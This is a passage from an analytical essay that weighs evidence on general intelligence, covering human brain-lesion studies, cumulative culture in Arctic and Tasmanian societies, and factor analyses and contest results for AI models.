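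Frontal and parietal damage can also harm areas that specialise in language, so the loss of reasoning might really be a loss of language. Woolgar and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 80 patients. They used brain scans of healthy people to map the multiple-demand network and the language areas, then measured how much of each patient's damage fell in these regions. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, but damage to the language areas did not. Damage to the language areas, but not to the multiple-demand network, predicted lower verbal fluency, which is tested by asking people to list as many words of a certain kind as they can.

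People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, provide more direct evidence. *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley and colleagues, 2005) describes three men who had great difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. The sample is small, and all three had learned arithmetic before they lost their language. The study shows that an adult can do some kinds of structured reasoning without intact grammar, but not that a child could learn to do so without it.

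The multiple-demand network is therefore a good candidate for a general mechanism, but it doesn't account for every mental ability. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* reports that patients did worse than healthy people on several standard tests of planning and mental control. These gaps were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences in fluid intelligence, but a gap remained on a test of noticing social blunders. The same researchers had found similar patterns in people with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia. Cosmides and Tooby would expect something like this if social understanding depends partly on its own mechanisms.

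The evidence is less certain for the tests that do seem to depend on fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence accounted for patients' lower verbal fluency in the multiple sclerosis study, but not in the smaller study of frontal patients.

### Physics without a physics module

MIRI argues that people never evolved separate modules for physics or heart surgery, so their ability to do both must be general. People surely didn't evolve such modules, but it doesn't follow that they use one general mechanism to do physics. They may use several older mechanisms together, or may have put an older mechanism to a new use.

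Reading is an example, because writing is too recent for a reading module to have evolved. Chiappe and MacDonald describe reading as a new combination of language and vision, both of which have specialised systems. They also report that reading skill correlates with IQ at about 0.6 to 0.7, and that most children need years of deliberate effort to master reading, although they learn to speak without lessons. So reading appears to need both specialised systems and something more general that helps people combine them.

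Doing physics probably works much the same way. A physicist can draw on systems for tracking objects, judging distances, comparing quantities and using language, and needs working memory to keep the parts of a problem in mind at once. The evidence doesn't show exactly how this happens, but it fits a mixture of general and specialized mechanisms better than a single mechanism or a set of completely separate modules.

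Premise 3 survives as a claim about what people can learn, not about how their minds are built. The human mind as a whole can master many fields that played no part in its evolution. Even Cosmides and Tooby accept this. They call human intelligence zoologically unprecedented and propose a theory of improvisation to explain it. The objection to premise 3 is that people have only modules, and therefore no general ability for a machine to acquire, but the best-known defenders of modules don't go that far.

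The stronger claim, that there is a single mechanism of general intelligence to discover and copy, doesn't have good support.

The mind's structure still affects how general human intelligence is. Cosmides and Tooby expect people to improvise successfully when they recombine familiar elements, but to get stuck when the elements themselves are new. Quantum mechanics is a difficult case for this view, because physicists make extremely accurate predictions about objects that behave unlike anything human ancestors handled. But physicists rely on mathematics that took many generations to develop, and no individual could have invented all of it.

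## Evidence from history and from experiments on culture

People learn most of what they know from others, as physicists learn mathematics. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that improve over generations because people learn from one another. Some anthropologists think it explains human dominance better than reasoning does. They argue that a person alone is a fairly poor problem-solver, and that people succeed because they grow up learning solutions that nobody could have worked out in one lifetime. If they are right, premise 2 attributes human dominance to the wrong ability.

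### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Humans occupy a wider range than any other land vertebrate. The descendants of tropical foragers had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and they survived there much more because of clothes, houses and weapons than because of genetic changes. Both sides accept this but disagree about where that technology came from.

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, attributes humans' advantages over other species to cause-and-effect reasoning, helped by cooperation and language. Plants and animals evolve poisons, armour and speed over many generations, but a hunter can think of a new trap in an afternoon, so the prey has no time to evolve a defence. In one of his examples, the Yanomamö of South America hunt armadillos by fanning smoke into a burrow, blocking the other exits where the smoke comes out, and digging where they hear the animal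 move. On one occasion, after several holes had missed, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited part of this method and improvised the rest. Language lets people pass on knowledge without losing it, as when someone teaches a neighbour to fish. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

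Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in a place like King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded there in November. A newcomer would freeze long before discovering what the Central Inuit knew. The Inuit sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, using needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no firewood, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat on a moss wick. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a wisp of down over its breathing hole and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. They also lacked springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed sinew to the side that stretches when the archer draws.

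Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they don't think this is enough to explain human success.

The two theories make different predictions about how well people understand their own techniques. If techniques come from reasoning, the people who use them should often know why they work. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating several kinds of fish that can contain dangerous toxins. The women agree on the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes a similar case, bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by long soaking and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a cook who relied on her own judgement might well stop too early.

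These examples are good evidence that people can keep up a practice without understanding it. They are weaker evidence about how the practice began, because whoever first soaked the manioc may have had a good reason that later cooks forgot.

Pinker also supports only part of the general-intelligence argument. He supports premise 2 but expects natural selection to have acted on many genes for intelligence, language and social life. He contrasts his theory with those that rely on one large mutation or on a change in overall brain size. His view is hard to reconcile with premise 4, which says that few changes were enough. Signs of selection on such genes wouldn't show whether he or Boyd and colleagues are right, because Boyd and colleagues also think that culture favoured bigger brains.

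### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues call it the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. Boyd writes in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people whose name for the main harbour means "lots of fat", had been raising children on the island for centuries.

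Boyd and colleagues contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. Amundsen sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to dress in skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in the Australian interior, near Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had been eating nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they may have skipped the preparation steps that made it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

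Franklin's men had two years and a strong motive to work out how to survive, so their deaths are strong evidence that intelligent adults can't quickly replace generations of local knowledge. But the test is imperfect. The Central Inuit lived in small groups, and 129 men in one place might have gone hungry even with Netsilik skills. The sailors also had a great deal of cultural knowledge of their own, though most of it was about ships.

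Amundsen's success supports both theories. His knowledge came from the Netsilik, but he learned it as an adult, in two years, from people whose way of life was foreign to him. A chimpanzee with the same teachers would have learned very little. Boyd and colleagues themselves point out that people have tried hard to bring up chimpanzees as humans and failed. Human dominance therefore still depends on a biological difference, and the dispute is over how much of that difference is an ability to reason and how much is an ability to learn from others.

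### Tools that people lost

An epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland in the 1820s and killed the older people who knew most. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The group couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish that were plentiful in the local streams. They remembered that such tools existed but didn't know how to make them.

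Migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. The population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. The new kayaks had the broad Baffin Island design rather than the slim local one.

This is better evidence than Franklin's expedition, because the Polar Inuit knew their country and what they were missing. Their brains were no different from their grandparents'. A small community short of food may have had little time or material for failed attempts at building kayaks, but it had 40 years to try.

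Tasmania is a more famous but more doubtful case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that over the next 8,000 years or so Tasmanians lost valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. He attributes the losses to there being too few people left to maintain difficult skills.

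In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or talent, and a large population is more likely to include one of them. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

- N is the number of people who learn from the same pool of experts.
- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert. It is larger for harder skills.
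- β is how much the learners' results vary.
- 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the distribution Henrich assumed.

With β = 1, a skill with α = 5 holds steady in a population of about 83, while a harder one with α = 7 needs about 616. Each extra unit of α multiplies the necessary population by about 2.7. If a population of 1,000 shrinks to 200, the easier skill keeps improving but the harder one begins to decline.

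Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to nearly every part of this. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. In simulations where children learn this way, population size has no effect on skill. It also has no effect if people copy the most common method. If they copy at random, it matters only within a certain range of sizes.

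The model also doesn't explain why a group would give up a tool it had become slightly worse at using. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a village that catches 100 fish a day with nets until a disease kills some of its members, after which it catches 90. Henrich's argument requires the village to switch to something easier, such as hand lines. But the village might keep its nets, since it has fewer people to feed, or spend more time practising.

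Bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. They made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They continued to weave baskets and build seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, so it is unlikely that they stopped making bone points because they lost the skill.

Vaesen and colleagues then looked for studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation, and found eight. Two supported Henrich's prediction, one of ten groups in Oceania and the other of 45 small food-producing societies. The other six did not, and in four of those, only the riskiness of the environment correlated with more complex culture. Supporters of the model have objected that the critics left out research linking population size to rates of innovation.

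The criticism seriously weakens population size as a general explanation and makes Tasmania a poor example. It does not undermine the broader cultural explanation, because Vaesen and colleagues dispute what makes technology more or less complex, not whether people depend on inheriting it.

### When copying helps a population

Boyd and colleagues point out that copying does a population no good if all it does is save effort. Suppose that knowing the right way to hunt yields 10 units of food and working it out takes effort equivalent to 4, so people who learn for themselves end up with 6. Copiers avoid that effort, but sometimes they copy a method that no longer works because the herds have moved. While copiers are rare, they average more than 6, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers and the methods become more out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are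 right only 60% of the time, because they then also average 6, which leaves everyone as well off as if nobody had ever copied.

Copying raises the average only if it also helps people find better methods. One way is for people to work things out themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. Another way is to start from an inherited design and make small changes. About half of all small random changes to a fairly good bow improve it, whereas a large change seldom works. People can also copy whoever is most successful, taking the shape of one person's bow and the sinew plaiting of another's, without knowing which feature matters.

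The Greenland kayak keel developed through a mix of these processes and deliberate reasoning. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude rudders below the waterline, where they turned out to steady the boat. Others improved the design over the next 50 years. The process began with Reimer identifying a problem, borrowing an idea from another kind of boat and testing it, though Boyd and colleagues tell it as a story about accident and imitation.

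### The wheel experiment and the puzzle box

In 2019, Derex and colleagues tested whether people could improve a device without understanding it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The positions of the weights affect both how hard the wheel is to set spinning and where its centre of mass lies. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

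The wheels became faster along the chains. But when Derex and colleagues showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would win, people late in a chain did no better than people at the start. In a second version, people also passed on a written theory, but this didn't speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two physical effects, and people who inherited one tended to neglect the other effect.

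Osiurak and colleagues, who study technical reasoning (the ability to work out what physical objects will do), repeated part of the experiment in 2021. In their chains, unlike the original ones, understanding improved along with the wheel. They concluded that people use reasoning both to learn from what others have made and to improve it.

Because such similar experiments gave conflicting results, the safest conclusion is that full understanding isn't necessary. Even in the original version, participants had to decide what to try next and which results to keep. Four sliding weights also allow far fewer arrangements than a kayak does, so trial and error can get further with them.

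Dean and colleagues (2012) ran the puzzle-box experiment in which children got further than chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. They tested each species in groups to find out what allows improvements to build up. The box had three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. The children were three or four years old, and those who reached the third stage tended to have had help from their companions. Children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won, and the researchers saw nothing comparable in the animals. This supports the cultural explanation, but the children also had language, so the experiment can't separate a talent for social learning from everything else that language makes possible.

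Children are often poor inventors. In a well-known task, a small bucket with a handle sits at the bottom of a narrow tube. Few children under five think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift the bucket out, though most can choose a hook when someone offers them one.

But young children can invent simpler uses of tools. Neldner, Reindl and colleagues (2020), in *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, gave 151 children aged two to five puzzles based on how wild apes get food, such as using a stick to fish something out of a box. About half the children came from San Bushmen communities in South Africa and the rest from an Australian city. Nobody showed them how to solve the puzzles, and they usually had only a minute or two. In both places, at least some children invented each of the 12 techniques, including cracking a plaster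 nut with a stone. The Australian children succeeded more often, so even solitary invention may depend on what children are used to.

On these problems, children without help did roughly what wild apes do. The results fit the idea that a human alone, without much inherited knowledge, isn't far ahead of an ape. They also fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, because many of the children were no older than the age when, under that theory, the gap in mental capacity between humans and apes starts to widen.

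### Learning from others and thinking for oneself

Social learning and individual reasoning may have evolved together, though most of these comparisons treat them as alternatives. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species that separated about a million years ago. Sumatran orangutans spend more time together than Bornean ones and so have more chances to learn from each other. The researchers gave 33 zoo-born animals physical problems to solve alone. A Sumatran orangutan's odds of solving a task were more than six times a Bornean's.

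Forss and colleagues think that species with good teachers evolve to be better learners in general, because learning from others and learning alone use the same mental skills. A comparison of two species can't rule out other causes, and the Sumatran orangutans were also more cautious and less rough with the equipment. But the result makes it harder to treat culture as a substitute for intelligence.

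A study of 280 children in Vancouver supports the same conclusion. In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021), children aged three to seven watched two adults play a game and then took over from one of them. The child divided four stickers between two baskets, and the other player chose a basket. Over four rounds, the children kept copying what the adult had done, even though this sometimes earned them fewer stickers. Those with higher scores for general mental ability copied more of the adult's pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice, though some children may have thought the tapping was part of the rules, because the adults' game also served as the instructions.

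Morgan and Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the kinds of thing people can pass on. Some animals also pass on behaviour accurately and build on it over generations, so Morgan and Feldman think researchers have been looking for the wrong difference between human and animal culture. They suggest that this open-endedness depends on an ability to carry out long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals.

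Culture's advantage is that it produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution can, not that the tools are more complex. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with no cultural learning.

An open-ended culture needs people who can learn almost any kind of skill, including skills none of their ancestors encountered, which is close to premise 3. The cultural explanation therefore still requires general intelligence, but under it, people use that intelligence mainly to learn from others and make small improvements, with an occasional large one. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that individuals reasoned their way to dominance, but much more plausible if it means that people could reason and learn from each other well enough for knowledge to build up.

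### What culture means for machines

If culture is the main cause of human dominance, one might conclude that a single very clever machine would gain little. Franklin's officers were clever but could not feed themselves. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* holds that fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population for generations, can produce far more sophisticated adaptations than any single genius could invent. On this view, an artificial genius would add only modestly to the work of billions of people.

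AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, at least in one domain, to the argument that one machine gains little. It surpassed centuries of accumulated Go knowledge by playing against itself, keeping what worked and building on it, much as a culture does but without a population of people. This worked because a computer can play a game of Go very quickly and the rules determine who has won. Someone testing a kayak, by contrast, has to build it and take it to sea. The argument is therefore much weaker where trials are quick and easy to score than where each trial takes months.

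A more basic problem is that this argument puts the machine in Franklin's position, cut off from people who know more. Language models are closer to Amundsen's position, with far more teachers than he had, because developers train them on an enormous body of human writing. On this second view, AI also has the cultural advantage, and in some respects has more of it than humans do. A person spends decades learning one or two professions, while one model can take in the textbooks of all of them, and its developers can copy the finished model exactly.

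Copying a model loses nothing, so α in Henrich's formula is zero, and no epidemic could wipe out a skill by killing the few who had it. But identical copies don't differ in skill, so β is zero too, and the formula gives no decline and no improvement, however many copies there are. A thousand copies can try a thousand different things, but they share the same blind spots, which is less likely with a thousand engineers from different schools. To get the benefit of a population, developers have to make the copies differ, or give them different experience and pass on what each one learns.

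Current systems are also worse at passing on what they work out than at copying. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a model works out a better method in one conversation, the method isn't available in the next unless someone saves it as notes or trains the model on it. People retain what they learn automatically, though imperfectly.

The written record is incomplete as well. Boyd and colleagues report that children in many societies learn by watching and practising, and that adults seldom explain what they do and often discourage questions. When people do give reasons, as the women in Fiji did, the reasons can disagree. Written accounts of sewing a waterproof boot may omit the step that makes it waterproof, so a system trained on text might not learn it. Such gaps matter more in surgery or laboratory work than in mathematics, where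 nearly everything important is written down.

Even so, the second view is the better one for any field that people have written about at length, because accumulated knowledge gives humans no lasting lead over a machine that can read it. But reading it doesn't put the machine ahead. Like the hunters who copy other copiers, a system that only repeats what people have found out will have the right methods only as long as somebody else keeps testing them in practice.

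## Tests of general and specialised AI systems

A learning method can be general even if every system it produces is narrow. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the standard example. One algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go.

AlphaZero was still a breakthrough, because until then experts had written a different program for each game. It beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It made up for its slower search by learning which moves were worth examining. It also played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, although it ignored the symmetries of the Go board.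 *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

A large language model uses the same weights to answer questions about law, medicine and code, whereas AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model that does well in one subject also tends to do well in others, as people do.

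### A common factor in AI test scores

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed language models' scores as if the models were people taking mental tests. They removed near-copies from 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

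Part of the difference comes from the tests. A language model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so its scores contain less random error than a person's. The average correlation fell to 0.63 on the six shortest tests. All 12 tests used text, and none measured spatial ability. Three of the scores, all for factual knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence, partly because the scores might reflect what the models had absorbed rather than how well they could think.

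Other researchers have found a large first factor. In Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), it accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models on six kinds of creative work. But the number of factors depends on the tests and the models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with a 2023 analysis that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

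A common factor can appear even if no skill helps any other. Suppose a company releases one model a year. Each time, one team raises the model's score in law by 10 points, and another team, using different data, raises its score in programming by 10. Across the releases, the two scores correlate perfectly, although nothing the model learned about law made it a better programmer. Shared training data can have the same effect, since collecting more text from the web usually brings in both more law and more code, so the model improves at both.

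Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of steady progress from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks: one of general knowledge, two of mathematics, one of programming and one of graduate-level science. The first factor initially accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation.

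So progress over time explains some of the common factor but not most of it. But the correction can't remove every such influence. At any given date, a rich company can afford more data, computing power and specialists in every field than a poor one, so its model will probably do better on tests of all kinds.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He divided the models by release date and analysed four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

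| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% would be important if it were reliable, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test on four benchmarks. He relies more on a fall from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks, based on seven models in each period. His tests confirm that both periods had a common factor, but not that the difference between them is more than chance. Correlations also tend to shrink when models become more alike. Once every model gets nearly full marks on an old benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so a weaker factor doesn't necessarily mean that models have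 specialised.

He also subtracted the common factor from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative. He interprets this as evidence of hidden trade-offs, in which improving at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on some must be below average on others. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

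Among the individual pairs of tests, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests that there are some narrower groups of skills beneath the common factor, as there are in people.

### Model size and near-copies

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for the size of the language model. In his statistical model, size influences several abilities, which together with measurement error determine the scores. The statistical model was better at predicting results on unseen benchmarks than existing methods that estimate abilities from scores alone.

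In Ilić and Gignac's sample, model size correlated with the common factor at 0.54, so it accounted for only about 29% of the factor's variation. Even if size explained all of it, that wouldn't count against the general-intelligence argument. If making a network bigger improves its performance in law, mathematics and programming, then one change has many uses, which is what premise 4 claims about human evolution. But developers usually train bigger models on more text, and comparing finished models can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the extra text.

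Many public models are also slightly altered copies of a few originals, so they are not independent cases. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and settled on one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

Each structure was also tested on how well it predicted answers that hadn't been used to fit it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chosen structure scored 0.95 and a single general factor scored 0.90. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, but they explained the correlations between benchmarks less well. A model's performance on a particular benchmark predicted its next answer on that benchmark better than its general ability did.

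### One number for every model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have taken only a few of these tests, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is on the same scale:

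expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is about 88% when α(C − D) is 2 and about 12% when it is −2. Suppose an old model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium benchmark and a hard one. Epoch can compare the two models because both took the medium benchmark.

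The index assumes, rather than shows, that capability has a single dimension, but the assumption fits the data fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). Epoch warns that these figures are inflated because models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

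A single score can also understate what specialised systems can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's warning that narrow models may get low scores on the index "despite being very capable within their domain". These analyses exclude the most specialised systems, such as chess engines, because they can't take the tests. A common factor among language models therefore describes products that developers designed to do many things.

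A strong common factor also doesn't show that any of these models is broadly capable. If every model were good at text and very bad at pictures, their text scores could still correlate almost perfectly. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people.

In one of them, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes needlessly. The researchers gave the language models a full record of their previous moves, so the models didn't need to remember anything. Even so, several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score on image tasks rose from 0.63 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. The 11 people in the comparison group averaged 0.98 with the same record of moves.

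The models did much better when the test was given as text. On a text version of Raven's pattern test, a small group of people got about 44% right and GPT-5 got 54% to 61%, depending on how it had to answer. On the picture version, people averaged 81%. Models have improved since GPT-5, so the size of these gaps is out of date, but the study shows how a model can have a high general score and still fail at something most people find easy.

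### General and specialised systems in the same contests

Comparing general and specialised systems directly gives better evidence of whether specialisation still helps. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students.

The specialist, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and used strategies people had designed for the contest. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. A hand-built procedure then grouped programs that behaved alike and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points in the live contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the official 50, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

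OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a newer and more general model, without the contest strategies. It wrote only 1,000 programs for each problem and kept to 50 submissions, yet it scored 396. During training it had developed its own method of checking its faster solution by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results. The designers of o1-ioi had built part of this strategy by hand.

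This shows that a general model can learn to do what engineers previously had to add. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general versus specialised training, because o3 was also a later model, had more recent training data and was tested after the contest was over. Although o3 could do many kinds of task, OpenAI had also trained it extensively on programming.

Hand-built strategies still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their system generated many solutions, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted solutions from each in turn, much as o1-ioi had done.

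*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that its model achieved a gold-level score of 439 on the same contest with up to 2,000 attempts at each subtask, and 508 with up to 5,000. The model also solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of a university contest, eight of them within 100 submissions. No human contestant can try that many solutions, so a gold-medal score doesn't mean the model solves problems as efficiently as a gold medallist.

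In September 2026, researchers were still developing specialised training for these contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines selected problems, artificial examples of reasoning and rewards for programs that run correctly. Specialisation can evidently still improve a given model, but o3 showed that the advantage may not last beyond the next general model.

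In *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Google DeepMind reported that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

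A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general model. Google had given Gemini good solutions to mathematics problems and general advice about olympiad questions, which is similar to the coaching human contestants get. But unlike AlphaProof, the same kind of model could also write a letter or a computer program.

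Chess is the clearest case where a specialised system still outperforms general ones. After a tournament between language models in August 2025, Magnus Carlsen guessed that the winner, o3, played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, is far stronger than Carlsen. Language models have improved since then, but a system that writes out its reasoning in words is badly suited to checking millions of positions a second.

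AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a large collection of known structures and calculates the positions of atoms directly. A language model can explain what AlphaFold does, but it has no comparable method of its own.

These cases support Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect specialists to beat a generalist that has to divide its resources. They are weaker evidence against the general-intelligence argument, because a general system can determine when a specialised one would be useful and then use it. A language model that can run software could use Stockfish to choose a move, just as a chemist can use AlphaFold without being able to predict protein structures by hand.

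### Whether training in one field helps in others

Contests and correlations don't show why one model does well in many fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, each ability needs separate work, and models become good at many things because customers want them and companies pay for all of that work.

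Both cases would produce a large common factor, and Epoch found one that accounts for about half the variation in its data. It also found a weak second factor, on which models scored high if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming and similar work. If skill at programming spread to everything else, these models should have been exceptional at mathematics too.

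Epoch considers this weak evidence for the contingent case, and the second factor was barely distinguishable from noise. Companies' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also supports that case, since they would have less reason to buy it if learning some skills brought all the others. But they might buy it because it improves many skills at once.

Transfer experiments can get closer to an answer by training a model in one field and measuring how its performance changes in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) began by comparing more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other fields.

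The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of task, while those that imitated solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

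Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards someone else's writing style on every line, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to overwrite skills unrelated to mathematics.

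This is better evidence of transfer than any factor analysis, because the copies began with the same size, release date and earlier training. It also explains how some researchers can find transfer and others find none. But Qwen3-14B's earlier training had already covered science, programming and much else. The training in mathematics may have helped it use what it had already learned, which is easier than learning a field from scratch. People also rely on earlier knowledge when they enter a new field, as a physics student does when moving into biology.

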